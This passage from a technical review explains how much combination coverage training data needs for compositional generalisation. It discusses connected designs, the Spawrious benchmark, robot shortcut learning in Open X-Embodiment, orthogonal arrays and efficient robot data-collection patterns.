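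The third step requires the object and context vectors to point in different enough directions. If replacing a cow with a camel changed the features in the same way as replacing grass with sand, no linear classifier could tell the two changes apart. Formally, the vectors for n objects and n contexts must together span 2n − 1 dimensions. ResNet-50 represents each image as 2,048 numbers, so the condition can hold for at most 1,024 objects and 1,024 contexts.

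The theorem assumes factorised features, but a network trained from scratch has to learn them from the same few combinations, so it needs far more than two contexts per object. When k is small, many features that mix object and context fit the training images as well as factorised ones do. In the experiments, features close to a sum appeared only when training covered more than three quarters of the grid, which left few combinations to predict.

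### Starting from a pretrained model

A developer can avoid this difficulty if a network has already learned suitable features from other data. Uselis and colleagues tested this with several pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They froze each model's features and trained a small network to read them. On the irregular shapes, accuracy on unseen combinations was:

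| Pretrained model | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

DINOv2's features gave slightly better results with half of the combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch did with 13 of every 14. Pretraining therefore reduced the coverage needed, but every model kept improving as coverage rose.

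The researchers also applied the three-step method from the theorem to the pretrained features, with k = 2. In every data set, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. All the models identified the backgrounds behind the rendered animals more than 90% of the time. No model was perfect on both factors, so their features only partly factorise.

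Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured this more directly. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP), compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. When they trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations in each data set, models with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations.

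The same paper proves that linear factorisation is necessary as well as sufficient in a simplified setting. Each factor has two values, and the classifier must recognise every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. Requiring the same probabilities is stricter than most developers need, since a classifier can be right every time even if its confidence varies with the training set. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recognising every combination with features that factorise imperfectly.

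### Generating unseen combinations

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, face the reverse task. They receive a description and have to produce the picture. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained such models from scratch on about 15,000 pictures of single coloured shapes. The table shows how often the models got both shape and colour right for combinations missing from training, with the average number of colours seen per shape in brackets:

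| Grid | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shapes, 8 colours | 38% (2) | 90% (4) | 100% (6) |
| 8 shapes, 8 colours | 42% (2) | 100% (4) | 100% (6) |
| 4 shapes, 16 colours | 59% (4) | 100% (8) | 100% (12) |
| 8 shapes, 16 colours | 100% (4) | 100% (8) | 100% (12) |

Every grid with at least six colours per shape reached 100% accuracy. With fewer colours, results varied widely. The 38% figure comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 38 points, and some of the other figures come from a single run. The number of colours per shape predicted accuracy better than coverage alone, but only slightly better than the total number of combinations. Twelve settings are too few to separate the effect of colours per shape from that of total combinations.

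In another test, Sethi and colleagues varied both the size and the coverage of the training set. With 15,000 pictures, for example, they could show 8 combinations 1,875 times each or 24 combinations 625 times each. Higher coverage consistently improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but more pictures per combination brought no consistent gain.

How much coverage the models needed depended on the properties they had to combine:

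| Properties combined | Property scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number of objects | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

In these runs the number of pictures grew with coverage, so the improvements do not come from coverage alone. The two weakest results likely have other causes, which more combinations may not fix. A given "size" covers a different area for a circle than for a triangle, so a model cannot learn size separately from shape. In pictures with several objects, the models often drew the objects touching, which merged them into one unrecognisable shape.

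### Scenes with several objects

An object's context also includes the other objects in the scene. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models on ten-by-ten grids that paired the values of two factors, with each value appearing alongside between two and ten values of the other factor. One grid paired the colour of a sphere with the colour of a cube, another paired an object's colour with its position relative to a second object, and a third paired colour with the number of objects.

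Accuracy on unseen combinations fell in all three grids as the gaps grew, least for pairs of colours and most for relative position. Unlike in the recognition experiments, larger training sets improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but the decline remained even with 100,000 images. When models got a colour wrong, they usually drew a similar one, and when they got the number of objects wrong, they were usually off by one. Their errors in position followed no clear pattern.

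The researchers then used ten kinds of everyday object, such as laptops, with two in each scene. The objects varied in apparent size and often partly hid one another. The models still generated familiar pairs well, but accuracy on unseen pairs dropped quickly as more pairs were missing from the training set. The models often drew only one of the two objects.

*Object-centric* models are designed to make recombination easier by giving each object in a scene its own vector. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared one with DINOv2, on which it was based. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors for small patches, and the object-centric version uses seven. A second network used these vectors to answer questions about computer-generated scenes. The test scenes contained only objects whose combination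 of shape, size and material was missing from training. On one of three data sets, the accuracy was:

| Coverage | DINOv2, small answering network | Object-centric, small | DINOv2, larger answering network | Object-centric, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Separate vectors for objects helped most with the small answering network, and the advantage mostly disappeared with the larger one. Neither design made up for low coverage. Kapl and colleagues also gave an answering network a list of the correct properties of every object, so it did not have to recognise anything. Its accuracy was nearly 100% after training at 80% coverage but at most about 80% after training at 20% coverage. Low coverage can therefore impair how a network uses even a perfect description.

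Variety again mattered more than quantity. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images at 80% coverage as with 40,000 images at 40% coverage.

### From grids to natural photographs

These experiments support spending a fixed budget on more pairings instead of more photographs of each pairing, but a developer could not use them to determine how many contexts cows and camels need. Eight colours out of ten were nearly enough for digits, six were enough for generated shapes, and thirteen out of fourteen were too few for the irregular shapes.

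Contexts in natural photographs are also harder to count. Red and blue are clearly separate values, but a lawn looks much like a meadow, so photographs of cows on one should help a model recognize cows on the other. Ten similar fields may add less useful variety than a field, a beach and a barn. A single named context can also vary a lot, since a beach looks different at noon and at dusk.

Most of the evidence comes from computer-generated images, and the photographs of toys and laboratory objects were taken in controlled set-ups. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to natural images. Large pretrained models are probably affected less than the networks trained from scratch. The losses that Gairola and colleagues found with unusual neighbouring objects were much smaller than those in the sparsest grids, although a model's training data may include such unusual pairings.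 In one data set that Kapl and colleagues used, replacing the backgrounds with unseen ones made little further difference to performance on questions about unfamiliar objects.

The tasks also differ, since many of the grid experiments required a network to identify both factors, while a cow classifier has to identify only the animal. Averaging results over both factors can hide large differences between them, as with the irregular shapes whose orientation transferred almost perfectly.

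To estimate how much coverage a task needs, a developer can follow Madan and colleagues in holding out one context for each object and training on a growing number of the remaining pairings, while keeping the total number of images fixed. If accuracy on the held-out pairings is still rising when the available contexts run out, collecting more contexts is likely to help. If accuracy has levelled off at a low value, the cause may be something that more coverage cannot correct, such as a size label that means something different for each shape.

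## How many objects should share a context

A designer who gives every object two contexts must still choose which objects share them. In the previous section's grid of four animals and four grounds, each animal shares one ground with the next, so the cells form a ring. The designer could instead put cows and camels on grass and sand, and horses and goats on snow and road. These two blocks also fill eight cells, with two cells for each animal and two for each ground.

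| Design | Filled cells | Information the ground gives about the animal | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ground per animal | 4 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Two blocks | 8 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Ring | 8 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Every animal on every ground | 16 | 0 bits | 1 |

A *part* is a set of animals and grounds that the filled cells link together. In the ring, cows share sand with camels, camels share snow with horses, and horses share the road with goats, so everything belongs to one part. Statisticians call a design with only one part *connected*. The blocks have two parts, because no filled cell links cows or camels to snow or road.

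Mutual information is the same for the ring and the blocks, because in both the ground narrows the choice from four animals to two. A designer therefore can't use it to decide which is better.

### What a connected design can separate

Suppose that one of a network's features measures brightness, and that its average in each cell is a number for the animal plus a number for the ground. The blocks might give these averages:

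| | Grass | Sand | Snow | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| Camel | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| Horse | – | – | 9 | 5 |
| Goat | – | – | 10 | 6 |

Camels are one unit brighter than cows, and goats are one unit brighter than horses, but the table doesn't show how horses compare with cows. If a cow contributes 1 and grass 2, the horse might contribute 3 and snow 6, or the horse might contribute 1 and snow 8. Both explanations fit all eight cells, but the first predicts 7 for a cow on snow and the second predicts 9. More photographs of the same eight pairings would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

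The ring shows how much snow contributes by putting camels on snow instead of grass, and goats on grass instead of snow. A camel contributes 2, so if camels on snow average 8, snow contributes 6, and if they average 10, it contributes 8.

The general rule comes from counting. With n objects and n contexts there are 2n unknown numbers. Adding any amount to every object in a part, and subtracting it from every context in that part, leaves all the observed sums unchanged. Each part allows one such shift, so a design with c parts determines only

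2n − c

independent quantities. This is 4 for one ground per animal, 6 for the blocks, and 7 for both the ring and the full grid. The one shift that remains in a connected design is harmless, because it moves all objects equally and leaves the differences between them alone. In the blocks, horses and goats can shift relative to cows and camels, so a difference between animals may really be a difference between grounds.

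The same argument applies to vector features, with one shift per part in each dimension. This is why the two-context result of Uselis and colleagues requires a single chain of filled cells. The blocks also give each object two contexts, but the result does not hold for them.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) reach the same boundary from a different assumption in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability, rather than its features, is the sum of an object term, a context term and a constant for each cell. Under this assumption, a model that has learned the seen cells perfectly also has the right distribution for every missing cell within a connected part. They also prove that the assumption alone does not determine cells that would join two parts.

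### Long chains and shared contexts

The smallest connected design for n objects and n contexts has 2n − 1 cells, which is 7 for the four animals. Random pairing needs more. With 100 objects and 100 contexts, about 830 random draws from the 10,000 possible pairings would connect everything 95% of the time, while fewer draws would often leave out some object or context. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, with d values per factor, it is enough for the number of random pairings to grow roughly as d log d, whereas the full grid has d² pairings.

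Even in a connected design, some comparisons can be less reliable than others. Comparing two objects at opposite sides of a large ring requires adding up many small differences, and their errors add up too. A context shared by all objects avoids this long chain. The table compares designs for 100 objects with the same total number of photographs, assuming the additive model is exact and all photographs are equally noisy. The last column shows how many times more photographs each design would need to compare its hardest pair of objects as reliably as the full grid does.

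| Design for 100 objects | Pairings | Mutual information | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,000 | 0 bits | 1× |
| One context for all, plus one of its own for each | 200 | 3.3 bits | 2× |
| Ring | 200 | 5.6 bits | 50× |
| Fifty 2×2 blocks | 200 | 5.6 bits | No number is enough |

A context shared by all 100 objects is therefore much more useful here than 100 contexts shared by two objects each. But every comparison then depends on the shared context being typical. If it is a dim barn that hides the animals' legs, the legs of all 100 animals will be hard to compare.

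### Whether training makes use of the links

A connected design makes it possible to separate object from context, but standard training may not separate them. Mahajan and colleagues removed one cell at a time from several benchmarks. Any three of the four Waterbirds cells form a connected design, so an additive model can predict the fourth. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 43.0% on Waterbirds, averaged over the choice of missing cell.

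Their own method, CRM, builds the additive assumption into the classifier. It first learns to predict object and context together, using a score for each plus an adjustable offset for each cell. It then treats all cells, including the missing one, as equally likely and calculates new offsets from the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Logit correction, an earlier method, adjusts a classifier's scores for the unequal frequency of the cells.

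| Training with one cell missing | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 |
| Group DRO | 42.3 | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| Logit correction | 75.5 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| CRM | 78.7 | 81.8 | 58.7 |

Keeping the offsets from training instead of recalculating them lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.7% to 55.7%. CRM's lead over logit correction was small on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but large on CelebA. CRM needs context labels for all the training data.

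### Blocks of dogs and backgrounds

The image benchmark *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) includes almost exactly the block design. It has about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, all made with an image generator. *Spawrious* gives an example of how blocks might arise in nature, in which two species live in one region in summer, two others live in another region, and the pairs swap places in winter. A classifier that learned the summer pattern would then assign animals to the wrong pair.

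In the *many-to-many* version of the benchmark, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share two different ones. In the test pictures, the pairs swap backgrounds. In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own background in most training pictures, 97% in one half of the data and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show all four breeds against the same generic background. At test time, each breed appears against a background that another breed had in training. The only exception is corgis in the medium version, which appear on snow, a background no breed had in training.

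The one-to-one version has the stronger correlation. If its two halves are the same size, the background gives 1.84 of the 2 bits needed to identify the breed, compared with 1 bit in the many-to-many version. But all four breeds also appear on the generic background, where a network has to use the dog itself to tell them apart. The many-to-many version splits the breeds into two groups that share no backgrounds. A network has to use the dog itself to tell a bulldog from a dachshund, but the background is always enough to tell either of them from a labrador.

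The table shows test accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50, where guessing would give 25%. CORAL penalises differences in the average and spread of features between subsets of the training data.

| Version | Standard training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 79.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 81.3% |
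| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 68.0% |

The six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested on this network each averaged 7 to 12 points lower in accuracy on the many-to-many versions. All six reached 98–99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. Every breed and every background was equally common in the many-to-many training data, so balancing the classes or weighting the filled cells could not have helped.

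These results are weak evidence that separate parts are harder to learn from than a single part with a stronger correlation. The easy and medium many-to-many versions have the same structure, yet standard accuracy differs by more than 30 points between them, so the pairing of breeds with backgrounds must matter a great deal. Lynch and colleagues chose the versions by how badly a standard classifier did on them and don't give a theoretical reason for the differences. A cleaner test would keep the breeds and backgrounds the same and swap two pairings to turn the blocks into a ring.

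### Pooling separate collections

Separate parts often arise when researchers pool data from several laboratories. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings, consists of many smaller data sets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one data set. They also tested three robot control models trained on the collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one data set, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another.

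Their theory concerns two data sets pooled in equal amounts. In each one, the factor that should determine the robot's action (such as the target object) is independent of the factor that should not (such as the camera's viewpoint). If the two data sets have no objects or viewpoints in common, the viewpoint reveals which data set a recording came from, and this is worth exactly one bit of information about the object. Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average of the two factors' entropies, which gives

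normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures the diversity within the data sets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the objects and one for the viewpoints in each data set. With equally common values, the formula gives:

| Objects and viewpoints in each data set | C | Mutual information | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
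| 4 of each | 8 | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| 16 of each | 16 | 1 bit | 0.2 |

The row with two of each is the block design. More diversity lowers the normalised value only because identifying the object takes more information. The viewpoint still rules out half of the objects, and the data set still has two unconnected parts. However, the shortcut becomes less useful, because a model that uses only the viewpoint must choose among more objects.

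Sharing objects or viewpoints between the data sets reduces the mutual information itself. Xing and colleagues measure sharing by a number S, which adds up how common the shared values are in each data set. It runs from 0, when nothing is shared, to 4, when everything is. Their upper bound is

normalised mutual information ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

Suppose that camera A films only a cup and camera B only a spoon, so the camera completely identifies the object. If each camera also films a plate, as often as it films its own object, then C is 2, S is 1, and the bound is 0.6, while the actual value is 0.4. Adding the plate lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.5 and also connects the design.

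The published proof of the bound works only if shared values are equally common in both data sets. For example, one photographer's collection might be 90% cows and 90% grass, and another's 90% camels and 90% sand, with no link between animal and ground within either collection. The collections share both animals and both grounds, so S is 4 and the bound is 0. But 41% of the pooled photographs show cows on grass, 41% show camels on sand, and only 18% show the other two combinations, so the mutual information between animal and ground is 0.32 bits. Pooled collections therefore need similar proportions as well as shared objects and contexts, or the developer has to reweight them after pooling.

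Xing and colleagues also suggest why the robots followed the scene instead of the instruction. In a simple linear model, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to that factor's covariance with the correct action. Moving two data sets further apart along one factor increases this covariance, so the model learns to use that factor sooner. In Open X-Embodiment, the images from different data sets are further apart than the instructions are.

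### Robots that followed the camera

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues trained models to make a simulated robot arm pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction determined the correct movement. Each of two training data sets paired a different range of camera angles with a different set of bowl positions, and the researchers tested the models with these pairings swapped. They trained two models from scratch, one without instructions, and fine-tuned π0, a large model already trained on many robot recordings.

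When the data sets had narrow, widely separated ranges of camera angles, the models relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. Adding more bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions but not the one without them.

The improvement from wider ranges is larger than the additive model would predict, since the two data sets still had no viewpoints in common. But nearby camera angles produce similar images. A view from 40 degrees looks much like one from 45 degrees, so wider ranges can link two data sets in practice even if the ranges don't overlap.

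Adding viewpoints can also make performance worse. In one comparison, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own. Success on swapped pairings fell to zero for one of the models trained from scratch. Five tasks had shared each of the two original viewpoints, so the viewpoint gave 1 bit of information about the task. With ten viewpoints it gave 3.3 bits, enough to identify the task, and the design had split from two parts into ten. A data set recorded one task at a time can split in the same way if the camera or background changes between tasks. Xing and colleagues found examples of this within Open X-Embodiment.

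They then fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two cameras. Each camera recorded 20 demonstrations of one instruction, with a different target object for each camera. People watched videos of the tests and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly went for the object associated with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
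|---|---|---|
| Each object from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object linked the data sets. Each original object still appeared from only one viewpoint, so some of the misleading correlation remained, but the robot stopped relying on it. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials, but the difference is large.

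Another possible reason the bridge worked is that it made the instruction necessary. In the original data, each camera was paired with a single instruction, so π0 could ignore the words without making errors. Once each camera recorded two tasks, π0 needed the instruction to determine which one to do. Adding a different new object for each camera would have had the same effect without linking the data sets. Xing and colleagues did not run that comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a shared object from the benefit of having more than one object per viewpoint.

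For the generated images in the last row, an image model redrew every frame as the other camera would have seen it. This fills in the missing pairings instead of linking them. In principle it removes the correlation entirely, but it worked less well than the bridge, perhaps because the redrawn frames were imperfect.

Swapping objects between images also helped. In a separate experiment, a banana always appeared with one camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the other camera and no tablecloth. A program cut out each fruit, filled the gap, pasted in the other fruit and put the original back elsewhere as a distractor. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a similar simulated test.

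### When objects do not need to share

Another robot study seems to support the opposite approach. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with a single, different object in each. They trained a separate model for each task, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and tested it with new objects in new environments.

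To test whether more objects per environment would help, they recorded four different objects in each of 16 environments, with 120 demonstrations per object. They then trained models on one to four objects in up to 16 environments. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a large video data set for training robots, quotes the scores for pouring water, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one object per environment, the score rose from 0.14 for one environment to 0.74 for 16. With four objects in each of the 16 environments, it was 0.73, despite four times as many demonstrations. Extra objects did help when there were only a few environments.

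Following their own recommendation, Lin and colleagues collected about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. The design therefore had 32 separate parts, more than in any experiment where Xing and colleagues saw models fail, but the resulting models succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks.

The likely explanation is that the object's identity did not determine what the robot should do. Every bottle required the same sequence of movements, whichever kitchen or office it was in. The details depended on where the bottle stood, and the demonstrators placed it at random on the table in every environment. Recognising the room therefore did not help a model work out where to reach, even though it was always enough to identify the bottle.

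The comparison of one object with four does not test sharing either, because each of the 64 objects appeared in only one environment. Both designs therefore had 16 separate parts and 4 bits of mutual information between environment and object. The experiment shows that variety within an environment added little once there were enough environments, but not what would have happened if the same bottles had appeared in several rooms.

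Comparing the two studies supports this explanation. Both used a type of model called Diffusion Policy and gave it no written instructions. It learned a shortcut when Xing and colleagues tied the bowl's position to the camera angle, and it worked in new rooms when Lin and colleagues let the bottle's position vary freely. But Lin and colleagues also used a much larger pretrained image network and many more environments, so the link between position and viewpoint may not explain the whole difference. A direct test would repeat their experiment but keep the bottle in one place within each room and vary that place only between rooms. If the explanation is right, the models should do badly when the bottle is moved within a familiar room.

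The label also determines which objects must share contexts in photographs of cows and camels. If the label is the species, each cow can have its own field, as long as the camels stand in the same kinds of fields. A program that identifies individual cows on a farm would instead need photographs of different cows in the same fields.

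## Balancing many nuisance factors at once

In photographs of cows and camels, the time of day, camera height and weather can become linked to the animal, just as the ground can. A developer who balances only the ground may leave the other links in place. Balancing all the factors together soon becomes impractical, because N factors with k values each have k^N combinations. Four animals on four grounds make 16 combinations. Adding four times of day raises the number to 64, four camera heights to 256 and four kinds of weather to 1,024, so a collection of 1,000 photographs could not show every combination even once.

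### Covering every pair of values

Experimenters in farming and industry faced the same growth. One of their remedies is the *orthogonal array*, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in the 1940s. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) defines it as a table with one column for each factor and one row for each combination to test. The array has *strength* t if, in any t columns, every combination of values appears equally often. Strength 2 therefore makes any two factors independent.

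For three factors with four values each, number the values from 0 to 3 and set

third = (first + second) mod 4

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. With the animal as the first factor, the ground as the second and the light as the third, this gives 16 of the 64 combinations:

| | Grass (0) | Sand (1) | Snow (2) | Road (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow (0) | Dawn (0) | Noon (1) | Dusk (2) | Night (3) |
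| Camel (1) | Noon | Dusk | Night | Dawn |
| Horse (2) | Dusk | Night | Dawn | Noon |
| Goat (3) | Night | Dawn | Noon | Dusk |

Each kind of light appears once in every row and once in every column. Every animal therefore appears once on each ground and once in each light, and every ground appears once in each light. No smaller set could do this, because each combination covers only one of the 16 pairs of animal and ground.

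As the number of factors grows, a balanced set needs a smaller share of the possible combinations. A different construction covers five four-valued factors with 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Lin and Stufken give an array that covers eleven two-valued factors with 12 of 2,048. For N factors with k values each, an array of strength 2 needs at least k² combinations and at least 1 + N(k − 1), so this lower bound grows only linearly with the number of factors.

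The drawback is that any two of the three factors determine the third. Neither the ground nor the light alone gives any information about the animal, but together they give all 2 bits. A network could learn that grass at noon means a camel. Such rules classify every training photograph correctly but give the wrong animal for all 48 missing combinations.

Statisticians call this *aliasing*, meaning that the effect of one factor cannot be separated from the joint effect of two others. Aliasing does little harm if each factor contributes separately, as in a network whose features factorise linearly. It can also be partial, as in the array with 12 combinations, where two factors correctly predict another in 8 of the 12. An array of strength 3 removes shortcuts that rely on two contexts, but for three factors with four values each it requires all 64 combinations.

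If the label is only the animal, a developer can use 16 combinations to avoid the shortcut. The developer chooses four settings, such as grass at dawn, sand at noon, snow at dusk and road at night, and shows every animal in all four.

| Design with 16 combinations | Pairs of ground and light shown | Information about the animal from the ground | From ground and light together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal array | 16 of 16 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
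| Every animal in the same four settings | 4 of 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Using the same four settings also means the network is never trained on snow at noon, so it may do badly there. These settings are a poor choice for a model that has to respond to all three factors, because the ground and the light always change together.

### Sixteen robot tasks out of 64

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang and colleagues trained a simulated arm to follow three-part instructions to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. They used an orthogonal array to choose 16 of the 64 possible tasks for training. The model succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A model trained on the same total number of demonstrations, spread over all 64 tasks, succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall.

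In the 16 training tasks, the object and the container together determined the button. A model that worked out the button from the other two instructions would have pressed the wrong one in every held-out task, so the high success rate rules out heavy reliance on this shortcut. The model probably didn't rely on it heavily because following the button instruction is easier than learning a rule that combines the other two. In photographs, the intended feature may not be so easy to learn. If dunes hide most of the animal, for example, the combination of ground and light could be easier to learn than the animal's appearance.

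To find out why some sets of tasks worked better than others, the researchers trained models on 55 sets. They counted how many of a held-out task's three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had appeared in training. Among training sets of the same size, success generally rose with this count, most clearly in sets of 12 tasks or fewer. Success levelled off at about 16 tasks. With an orthogonal array as the training set, all three pairs of every held-out task appear in training.

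Loss on the training tasks did not show how well the models handled unfamiliar tasks. For models trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks, the loss on familiar tasks stayed between 0.0065 and 0.0067. On unfamiliar tasks, the loss was 0.034, 0.015 and 0.008, and the success rate was 1%, 24% and 82%.

When demonstrations were scarce, the 16 tasks gave better results than all 64. With 320 demonstrations, for example, each of 16 tasks would get 20, while each of 64 would get only 5. The advantage narrowed as the total number of demonstrations grew.

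A check with human demonstrations was less informative. People steered a simulated arm through 9 of 27 tasks, again chosen with an orthogonal array. The model trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 11.7% of attempts at those tasks and 13.0% of attempts at the others. The model did no worse on new combinations, but its success rate was so low, even on the tasks it was trained on, that this result is weak evidence for the design.

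### One demonstration per task

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only four tasks, in which each object always went with its own container and its own button, so any one part of the instruction was enough to identify the whole task. The model did well on those four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. After a short second round of training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on those 60 rose to 54.7%.

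The 60 tasks were absent only from the first round of training, so the 54.7% success rate does not measure performance on unseen combinations. But a model trained from scratch on the same amount of data did much worse. The first model had apparently already learned to grasp, place and press, and needed only a few examples to connect these skills to separate parts of the instruction. Last-layer retraining works for a similar reason.

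When the second round had only 16 or 32 demonstrations, tasks from an orthogonal array gave higher success than randomly chosen ones. A second round with one demonstration of every task made a model worse if it had already learned from the 16-task array, perhaps because the model overfitted the 64 new examples.

### Tasks whose parts depend on each other

In the button task, the right container is the same whichever button comes next. Wang and colleagues designed another task in which the first step depends on the instruction for the second. The robot had to put one object into a container of its choice and then a second object into a named container, without using the same container twice, so it had to avoid the named container on its first move.

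They trained models on 12 of 36 tasks and varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and named container appeared in those tasks. With fewer pairs, success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot more often put the first object into the container meant for the second. Success on the training tasks rose, probably because each pair had more demonstrations. In this experiment, the training set had to cover the particular pairs that determined the right action, in addition to covering every value equally often.

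Giving the model only the part of the instruction for the current step can prevent misleading links between instructions. This worked well on the button task, even with few training tasks. On the two-object task, however, the partial instruction for placing the first object didn't specify which container to avoid. A model that received the full instruction put the object in the wrong container much less often, provided its training had covered all the relevant pairs.

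### Stairs, Ls and diagonals

An orthogonal array keeps the number of combinations low but doesn't account for the work of moving from one to the next. Someone who records robot demonstrations by hand has to swap the object, change the tabletop or raise the table. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured effort by the number of such changes. With N factors of k values each, covering every combination takes on the order of k^N changes, while showing every value at least once takes on the order of kN. For five factors with four values each, that is roughly 1,000 changes versus 20.

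They compared several cheap patterns. On the grid of four animals and four grounds, with equally many photographs in each filled cell, three of these patterns look like this:

| Pattern | Filled cells | Separate parts | Information the ground gives about the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: cow on grass, camel on sand, horse on snow, goat on road | 4 | 4 | 2 bits |
| L: the cow on every ground, every animal on grass | 7 | 1 | 0.5 bits |
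| Stair: cow on grass, camel on grass, camel on sand, horse on sand, and so on | 7 | 1 | 1.1 bits |

The L and the stair are connected designs of the smallest possible size. The L has lower mutual information between animal and ground, but this measure does not reflect that camels, horses and goats appear only on grass in the L, and that sand, snow and road appear only with cows. In the stair, which is stronger in this respect, most animals appear on two grounds and most grounds with two animals.

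In simulation, the robot had to pick up and place an object or open a door. When two factors with ten values each varied, all three patterns nearly matched complete coverage in the pick-and-place task, with about 20 changes instead of 100. The stair did slightly better than the other two. When five factors varied, only the stair clearly beat random combinations. It was also the only pattern that improved much when the number of demonstrations doubled from 500 to 1,000.

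Gao and colleagues then had a real robot arm put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied the fork's type and position, the container, and the table's height and surface, and recorded 160 demonstrations for each pattern. Each test in that kitchen combined two unfamiliar settings. A model trained on the L pattern together with BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot recordings, succeeded in 59 of 90 tests. A model trained on the L pattern alone succeeded in 28, and one trained on BridgeData V2 and new demonstrations without deliberate variation succeeded in 22.

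Results differed greatly between pairs of factors. The robot succeeded in 8 of 9 tests that combined a new fork with a new table surface, but in only 2 of 9 that combined a new fork position with a new table height. Position and height both change how the arm has to move, so a robot can't simply add together what it has learned about each. A developer could collect extra demonstrations for pairs like these and use the pattern that needs fewer demonstrations for the rest.

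In two kitchens that the robot had never seen, the results were:

| Demonstrations | With BridgeData V2 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| L | 24 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| No variation | 1 of 40 | – |

Variation clearly helps, but the stair's lead over the L is less certain, because it rests on seven attempts and the L beat the stair when the older recordings were left out. Gao and colleagues tested the diagonal only in simulation.

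### Spending more on neglected factors

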